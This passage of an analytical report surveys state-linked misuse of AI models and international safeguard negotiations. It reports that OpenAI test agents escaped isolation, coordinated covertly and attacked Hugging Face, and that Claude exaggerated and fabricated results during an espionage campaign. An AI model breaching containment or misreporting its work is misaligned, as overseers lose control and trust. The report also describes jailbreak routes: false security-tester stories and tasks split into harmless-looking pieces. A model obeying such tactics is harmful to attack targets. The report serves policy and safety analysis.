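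To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults using 20 of the site's articles about the war in Ukraine, half from before the switch and half from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible.

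AI seems to have made this propaganda more plentiful without making it more convincing. But the operators changed their sources at the same time as their method, and Wack and colleagues can't rule out other, unseen changes. The rewritten articles also served mainly to make the site look real. The study didn't test whether having more of them helped the invented stories spread, which may have mattered more to the operators.

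### GoLaxy

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe a more ambitious system, meant to profile people and write messages tailored to each of them. Researchers at Vanderbilt University, who published their findings from the documents in August 2025, said GoLaxy had collected data on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents also describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan.

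GoLaxy denied building a network of fake accounts or a profiling tool, or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. Even if the documents are genuine, they are better evidence of what the company collected and hoped to sell than of what it achieved. They don't show that the company ran a campaign in the United States or that its tailored messages changed anyone's mind.

### What the companies' threat reports describe

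OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish reports on people who misuse their models. WPTV's *Evolution, not revolution* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such networks for OpenAI, described their use of AI as "new tools to do the same old job".

The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reports that a Chinese operation that OpenAI calls "Sneer Review" used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. The operation then used ChatGPT to write an article claiming that the game had faced a widespread backlash.

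More recent operations also use AI for office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators also used ChatGPT to write code to log in to several social media platforms automatically, and to polish their work reports. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two groups of accounts that were probably Chinese and had joined American arguments about AI. This finding especially needs outside confirmation, because an AI company benefits if the public thinks its critics have foreign help.

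Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations. It rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. These are five of them:

| Who ran it | Apparent sponsor | What it produced | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking coordinator in the Central African Republic | Russian state, through the influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group | Daily radio news and forged government documents | 4 |
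| Staff of three Iranian propaganda bodies | Iranian state | Campaign plans, fake personas and propaganda in several languages | 3 |
| One operator with a network of about 300 fake influencers | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Attacks on the Muslim Brotherhood and ghost-written testimony for the UN | 3 |
| A French advertising agency | Unidentified clients | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
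| An Istanbul technology company | Unidentified clients | About 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysian politics | 2 |

Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no response from real people. The Central African operation did best because it had a radio station, which Wagner had created and funded in 2017. Claude wrote scripts for the station and employment contracts that required loyalty to "Russia and its contingent". When the operator asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would go after them, Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

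Anthropic can't follow content once it leaves its service, so the ratings depend partly on what other companies and researchers can see. The Central African case is among the better supported because All Eyes on Wagner, the investigative project that alerted Anthropic, independently confirmed who was involved.

### GTG-1002

People fear that AI could break into networks with little human help. The best-known case involves a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

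Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, so the operators pretended to be employees of a security company testing its clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted through the stolen data, mostly with publicly available tools.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. But Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. If the hackers also worked by hand or with other software, Claude's share was lower.

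Claude also often exaggerated its success and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts doubted parts of the account. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other companies could look for on their networks. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more cooperation from a model than ordinary users do. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. LeCun also had an interest, because Meta published such models.

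Anthropic also corrected a statement in its public summary that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Beaumont's objection is the most serious, because outsiders had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own account for the attribution to China and the share of work done by AI. Tentler's is weaker, since the operators' cover story is a common way to get around a model's refusals, and most of their attacks failed anyway. Google reported a similar case that month, in which a China-linked group got help from Gemini by claiming to be in a hacking competition.

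### Cyber operations in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 report includes technical traces for many of its cases, which partly addresses Beaumont's complaint. In one case, Anthropic connects Russian-speaking hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. If that is right, the hackers work for a state agency rather than a proxy. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. Their AI agents monitored whether security software detected their malware, and rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected.

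Two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices. Microsoft's description supports the account of how the hackers worked, but not the details of what Claude did for them.

Members of another group look more like future contractors. The group worked in Chinese, probably from Changsha, and two of its members were undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about 50 organisations and ran AI agents around the clock to search for unknown flaws in security products. It also gathered material that matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic doesn't name a client.

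Anthropic thinks the skill of an attack is now weak evidence of who is behind it, because individuals with AI can run campaigns that once took a team. Investigators used to treat an unusually skilled attack as a sign that a state was responsible, but a government can now more plausibly deny involvement and blame a criminal or a student.

### Guarded services and models that nobody monitors

Most of the documented cases involve closed commercial models with safeguards. The groups got around these safeguards with false stories, fake accounts, stolen login details or resellers that hid the groups' locations. The safeguards stopped only some requests. In February 2026 ChatGPT refused to help a user connected to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But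 the same user had also asked it to edit progress reports on other covert operations, which gave OpenAI a view of the wider programme.

Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacker, but refused less consistently when the hacker split the work into harmless-looking pieces.

Fewer documented cases involve open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to generate commands to run on a victim's computer. The team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so Hugging Face could at least have cut off its access.

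Nobody outside a group can cut off its access to a model it runs on its own machines. A consultant used Claude to write the software for Mali's surveillance system, which is designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards, but the finished system uses a local model to compile dossiers on phone users. Anthropic banned the consultant's account and says the ban had no effect on the system. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets, including sites in Taiwan, and also connected the software to a model on an internal network.

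These numbers can't show which kind of misuse is more common, because AI companies find misuse by looking at activity on their own services and so report mostly on their own models. Anthropic learned about the local models in Mali and China only because the people involved also used Claude. If a group used only a downloaded model, there would be no activity on a company's service to examine. Investigators would have to find the group's server, obtain leaked documents or catch a mistake in what it published, as they did with DC Weekly.

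Safeguards on closed models appear to push some users towards less guarded ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users of Chinese-language accounts who wanted help with phishing and malware and also asked ChatGPT what more they could automate with DeepSeek. Anthropic found a platform for life scientists, some connected to military institutes, whose developer used more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. However, groups that have to use a weaker model may get less help.

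### Has a state given a proxy an unguarded model?

One fear is that a government will give a militia or criminal gang a powerful model without safeguards. The closest documented case involves the network behind DC Weekly. In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that it accused of running fake news sites for Russian military intelligence. The Treasury said the agency had paid for a server to run the organisation's generative AI tools, so that foreign hosting companies couldn't block them, and had helped pay the rent on the apartment where the server stood.

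Recorded Future reported in 2025 that the network was running uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own machines. In two years it had switched from an OpenAI model to one that no company could monitor, and a state had apparently paid some of the costs.

Neither account shows that Russian intelligence chose Llama or supplied it to the group, which could have downloaded the model itself. The Treasury also didn't have to prove its accusations in court. No other case described here shows a government deliberately giving a proxy an unguarded model either, so that scenario is best treated as a forecast.

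At present a government has little reason to give its proxies a generative AI model without safeguards. They can already download capable models, so money, computing power and information about targets are more useful to them. The model could also leak from a proxy to the government's enemies.

Some armed groups may not need a patron's help. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, hiding its purpose and splitting the work across many sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what went wrong. It had also built simulation software that works offline, so it can continue some of its work without Claude.

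The forecast would become more plausible if the best models became hard to get. The US government has restricted access to one of Anthropic's most capable models, and the Chinese government has drafted export controls on the weights of China's largest models. If a model could do something that no public model can, a proxy might get it only from a government or a thief. Finding such a model on a militia's computers would be much stronger evidence of state help than finding Llama there, though investigators would still have to rule out theft.

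## How speed and scale enlarge the harm

Most of the misuse by state-linked groups has been limited, such as a fake news site or a few stolen mailboxes. Weak safeguards could lead to much greater harm if enough people use a tool, enough copies of it exist, and nobody can respond in time.

### Many attempts

Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. One gets through if users send a hundred, and 10,000 get through if they send a million, although the filter is equally effective in both cases.

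An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. Account monitoring therefore matters more as attempts multiply, but a downloaded model has no accounts to monitor.

Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that blocks a request once will probably block it again. But attackers also learn from their failures, and skilled ones succeed much more than 1% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report* found that they get through about half the time within ten attempts. If attempts were independent, that would mean safeguards stop only about 93% of them.

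Most requests that get through lead to no harm, because the user is only curious or can't carry out the plan. Volume matters most for harms that add up, such as fraud. For a mass-casualty weapon, the number of answers matters less than whether one of the 10,000 reaches someone who can use it.

AI also makes each attempt cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long run at a simulated attack on a company network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could run DeepSeek's model about 840 times. However, DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, and repeating a run helps only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually fails.

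### Copies nobody can recall

When the developer of a hosted model learns of a new jailbreak, it can update its filters for every user at once. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June 2026. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. It can release a safer version later, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

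An open-weight release is harder to reverse than most other decisions that weaken safeguards. A government can restore a testing rule, and an army can take a tool off its network, but a government that regrets encouraging an open-weight release can only try to prevent further releases.

The danger from a published model may fall after its release as defenders repair the flaws the model can find, or rise as people retrain it or connect it to better tools. UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it didn't try to get their best performance.

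The cost of hardware keeps the largest models out of many people's reach only temporarily. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models of a year or less earlier.

### One flaw in many places

Organisations that use the same model share its weaknesses. If hidden instructions can hijack one company's AI agent, they may well hijack others built on the same model. A new version doesn't always fix these weaknesses, since one public jailbreak worked on two successive DeepSeek models.

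In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures can combine into a disaster even if each part seems to work as intended. Chin gives the example of a supply chain run so tightly that a minor disruption spreads through all of it.

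If an army used one model to summarise intelligence, draft a plan and check the draft, the model might miss its own mistakes. Using a different model for the check would help, though the army would then have two models to test and protect.

Shared software also has an advantage, because one repair protects everyone who installs it. How much this helps depends on how quickly people install the repair.

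### How long defenders have

The first model with a dangerous new ability is usually closed, so defenders have time to prepare before an open-weight model has the same ability without filters or monitoring. Estimates of the delay between the two models vary.

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag in general AI abilities at 3 months. In May 2026, it put the average since January at 4 months. For hacking, UK AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate for hacking was 6 to 7 months.

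These figures don't show that open-weight models are steadily catching up, because the general lag grew slightly while UK AISI's figure for hacking shrank. UK AISI also measured a shorter lag on brief hacking tasks than on simulated network attacks, though it had fewer simulated attacks and treats them as weaker evidence. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, in which case a measured lag of four months could be closer to eight.

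A developer can close the gap on a particular skill much faster. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, released in August, built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the closed models behind a large jump in hacking ability in April, did so in 56. Kimi K3 had not fully exploited any of the test's flaws in July. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in warning about it. Similar results on one test also don't mean that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos at everything.

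Generative AI leaves defenders far less time to install a repair after a software maker publishes it. An attacker can study the repair to find the flaw it fixes, then attack people who haven't installed it. This used to require scarce expertise, but Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs into working attacks. For Windows, the slowest of the model's eight complete attacks took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

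Epoch AI showed in October that an open-weight model could do this too. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the changes that the browser's maker, Mozilla, had since published but not yet sent to users. The model built a working attack on each of six successive releases, for about $1,000 each. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop and could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page.

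Criminals and spies were already quick to exploit newly disclosed software flaws. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and one in a product called Marimo in under ten hours. The attackers may not have used AI in either case.

Repairs usually take much longer. A researcher who finds a serious flaw customarily gives the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before going public, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. That wait alone could use up most of a four-month lag. The security expert Himanshu Anand argues that the custom assumes nobody else is likely to have found the flaw, which is a less safe assumption when many people have AI that can look for it.

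Customers then have to install the repair. Axios notes that most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that the victims haven't repaired. Staff often need to check first that a repair won't crash anything, and many repairs require shutting a system down for a while. So a lag of several months may be long enough to protect a browser that updates itself, but much too short for a hospital with old equipment.

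### The case that defenders gain too

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that attackers have had the advantage until now because they need only one gap, while defenders have to protect everything. AI could reverse this if it helped software makers find nearly all the gaps first.

CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. One Firefox release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had helped find, 180 of them rated high severity. The Chinese developer Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

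GLM-5.3 could still attack Firefox in September and October, months after that wave of repairs, so enough flaws remained for an attacker even after hundreds had been found.

The same experiment also gives defenders some hope. All six attacks relied on a previously unpublished flaw to break out of the browser's protections, which Mozilla fixed after Epoch AI reported it. iXBT adds that the researchers spent around $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in the same way and failed, though a better model might succeed.

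People may now be the main bottleneck in fixing software flaws. While Anthropic's researchers were confirming and reporting one Firefox flaw, Claude found fifty more ways to crash the browser, and someone then had to examine each one. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations use AI agents to find and repair flaws themselves, without waiting for a supplier. That would save time, but an organisation's own repair could break the product, and a small clinic might have nobody able to notice.

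Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports his point that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos has the stronger argument except where one company can repair the software for everyone.

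The harm also depends on who gets a new model first. Vetted defenders have months to prepare if the developer gives them the model first, but publishing the weights gives it to attackers on the same day as defenders. A government that encourages a rushed release to keep up with a rival therefore leaves its own hospitals, as well as its rival's, less time to prepare.

### The attack on Hugging Face

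The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that hundreds of AI agents can take part in one operation. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

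A person reading one of those messages or files every minute, day and night, would need about seven weeks to finish, so people couldn't have supervised the agents by reading everything as it happened. But the number of agents doesn't measure the damage, because hundreds of them may have repeated the same work.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. That was slow for a developer running the models itself, though OpenAI could at least contain the agents once it knew.

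The attack on Hugging Face resulted from a failure in testing, not from a government's decision. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. The case therefore shows how far a mistake can spread when many agents work together, but not that rivalry makes such mistakes more likely.

### Language models in simulated crises

Speed is especially dangerous in a military crisis, when leaders may have only minutes to decide. Several researchers have tested what language models would do in such a crisis.

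*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early study in which models made decisions for invented countries. Most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear attacks. The escalations were sudden and unpredictable. Those models are now old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

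*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced its own intended move and then secretly chose its actual move. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland or went further. The models differed in how often they crossed each threshold:

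| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, but a rule changed it to all-out war. The rule occasionally replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

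The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time in response to nuclear threats or attacks.

GPT-5.2 changed the most under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suspects that training on human ratings made the model restrained until defeat was close, though outsiders can't confirm this. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

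Payne acknowledges that the scenarios were artificial, with fictional states and game-like conditions for victory. Some instructions also encouraged aggression, such as a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again and a profile describing one leader as unpredictable. No people played the same games, so we don't know how much more aggressive the models were than people would have been, but Payne cites an earlier study in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

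The 95% figure also partly reflects how many chances the players had to use nuclear weapons. The games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision independently carried a 2% chance of a nuclear attack, 47% of such games would include at least one attack.

Models choose nuclear weapons much less often when they answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice of eight American and Chinese models in 151 scenarios on nuclear policy. In the 76 scenarios that concerned escalation, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Z.ai's GLM. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended a nuclear attack most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend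 no escalation.

The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. An officer who asked only once could easily mistake a chance answer for one the model gives consistently.

Neither study shows that an army would give a model control of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A more plausible danger is that a model gives hurried officials a misleading assessment or leaves out the peaceful option. Neither study compares guarded and unguarded versions of the same model, so they can't show how much worse this would be without safeguards. But the models in Jensen's study rarely refused, which suggests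 that ordinary refusal training wouldn't stop them from giving such advice.

### From harm to catastrophe

Chin uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. Some of the simulated crises ended in nuclear war, which would meet that definition, but none of the real attacks described here came close to that scale.

To cause catastrophic harm, a cyberattack would probably have to disable systems that people need to survive, in many places at once, and keep them down. The attacks on Firefox worked against one browser, and UK AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. Cheap attempts and flaws shared by many systems make a larger attack easier to imagine, but they don't show that an attacker could stop victims from restoring their systems.

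The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models exceeded its expert baseline by up to 60% on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. But a beginner with good answers can still fail in the laboratory, for reasons that are hard to describe to a chatbot.

In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only ordinary internet resources. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main measure, completion of the core tasks. About 5% of those with AI succeeded, compared with about 7% of those without.

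The result is reassuring about those models, but it doesn't prove they gave no help. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Newer models may help more. We can learn little from the trial about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked and are more likely to work for a state.

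In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than a survey in which people only report a change of opinion.

This does not necessarily contradict the study of DC Weekly, where AI made propaganda more plentiful but no more convincing, because the two measured different things. The Russian-linked site used an older model to rewrite articles, while canvassers and debaters have to respond to the people they want to persuade. A state-linked group that wanted the same advantage would first have to get its targets to listen, which most of the influence operations Anthropic found failed to do.

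Persuading a population to accept a coup or a government to start a war is also much harder than persuading someone to donate. A campaign to do either would have to keep working for longer, despite rival messages and people trying to expose it.

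## Can rivals keep safeguards while they compete?

Rivals sometimes agree on safety measures while they compete. American AI companies did so in September 2026, and the American and Chinese governments set up a way to discuss AI risks that month. Nearly everything they have agreed to so far is voluntary or vague, so it is hard to tell whether any of them would keep a safeguard that put them at a serious disadvantage.

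### What American companies accepted

On 2 June 2026, the US government issued an order on voluntary testing of AI models before release. A developer that is in a hurry or expects bad results can decline. Although the government was unwilling to require companies in general to test their models, that month it ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to the models Fable and Mythos.

On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that the industry had to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied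 the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios.

The executives found it easiest to agree on the least burdensome step, putting evaluators inside their companies. An evaluator doesn't slow a company down unless somebody acts on the findings, whereas a company that slows down falls behind any competitors that don't. American companies that agreed to delay their products might also break antitrust law. The government could remove that obstacle, so Trump's answer probably mattered more than Zuckerberg's.

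On 29 September Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, NDTV Profit reported.

On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for these promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire its auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have independent board committees review whether they are complying.

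The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. OpenAI's agents did that in July, and a company has selfish reasons to prevent it. The published milestones do not cover refusing strangers' requests for help with weapons, or when a company may publish a model's weights. Each company also chooses its own auditor, who may not want to lose the client.

The accord is still evidence that a government may ask its companies for precautions even while racing a rival. In mid-September, Trump rejected calls for guardrails because he wanted to stay ahead of China, but he signed a set of them two weeks later. These guardrails slowed the companies only a little, which probably made them easier to accept.

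### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping decided at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of AI safety talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued such talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Washington to attend, but also for Beijing to say little.

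The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump said beforehand he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control.

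The announcement left out most of what the channel would need to work. The White House gave no starting date, and it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). A person close to the Chinese negotiators said they had run short of time and planned to take up specific problems in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television.

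Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the American side. On 10 November he said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the agenda item most directly relevant to tools with weak safeguards.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the results they announced were about military AI instead. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the rule in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The broad version requires humans to take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, while the narrow one requires only that no "major military operation"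 start without a human. An army could follow the narrow version and still let software choose every target once a general had approved the operation.

The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Joe Biden and Xi had made a clearer agreement in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

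Trump also said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". This was a change for him, but he didn't say what the guardrails would contain or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his own term for AI.

The officials' round of talks was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. Neither government seems to have published a result by early December, so it is unclear what the meeting produced or whether it took place.

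The US and China kept competing while they talked. Three days before their leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent called the lead of American AI companies "our shield", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that lead may have helped the two governments talk. He told AFP that Trump's confidence in it gives him more freedom to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

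### What a working agreement would need

Two rivals who want to hold each other to a safeguard need a rule that both can state in the same words, a way to check it, and a cost for breaking it. Checks and costs can partly stand in for each other. Suppose a state gains G by breaking the rule, the other side catches it with probability q, and getting caught costs it C. The state does better by keeping the rule if

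q × C > G.

To deter cheating, the penalty has to be only a little larger than the gain if the other side catches 90% of violations, but more than ten times the gain if it catches 10%. Good checks matter a great deal between the United States and China because neither can punish the other severely without hurting itself.

The US and China have not yet settled what would count as an "incident" for their planned AI channel. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked AFP whether the term would include the theft of a model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

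A government also can't report incidents that its companies haven't told it about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how hard this would be, because OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents were probably responsible. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Washington couldn't have confidently told Beijing during those nine days that the attack was an accident. Beijing might not have believed it anyway, since a government that had ordered such an attack would say the same thing.

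The commentary from the Chinese account proposes agreeing on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that doesn't report them, but it doesn't specify the penalty. Because the talks take place within trade negotiations, each side could threaten to withdraw a tariff cut. That would give the rule some force, but a dispute over soybeans could also shut down the safety talks.

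Even a perfect communication channel between the two governments would do little to keep safeguards in place. It could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it would not require either government to test a model or delay a release.

### Checking open-weight models

Rivals could most easily start with open-weight models, because either government can test the other country's models without entering a laboratory. A Chinese institute could test OpenAI's gpt-oss just as CAISI tested DeepSeek's models.

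Suppose both governments barred developers from publishing any model that can build a complete attack on even one flaw in ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome. Kimi K3's release in July would have complied, judging by the British and American tests, but GLM-5.3's release a month later would have broken the rule, judging by Anthropic's. Beijing would have a reason to dispute results from Z.ai's competitor, but Z.ai published the weights, so a Chinese or neutral laboratory could settle the dispute by repeating the test.

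Users can remove a model's refusals, so a rule that it must refuse dangerous requests would be much less useful than a rule based on what it can do without them. Testers should remove the refusals before measuring what the model can do.

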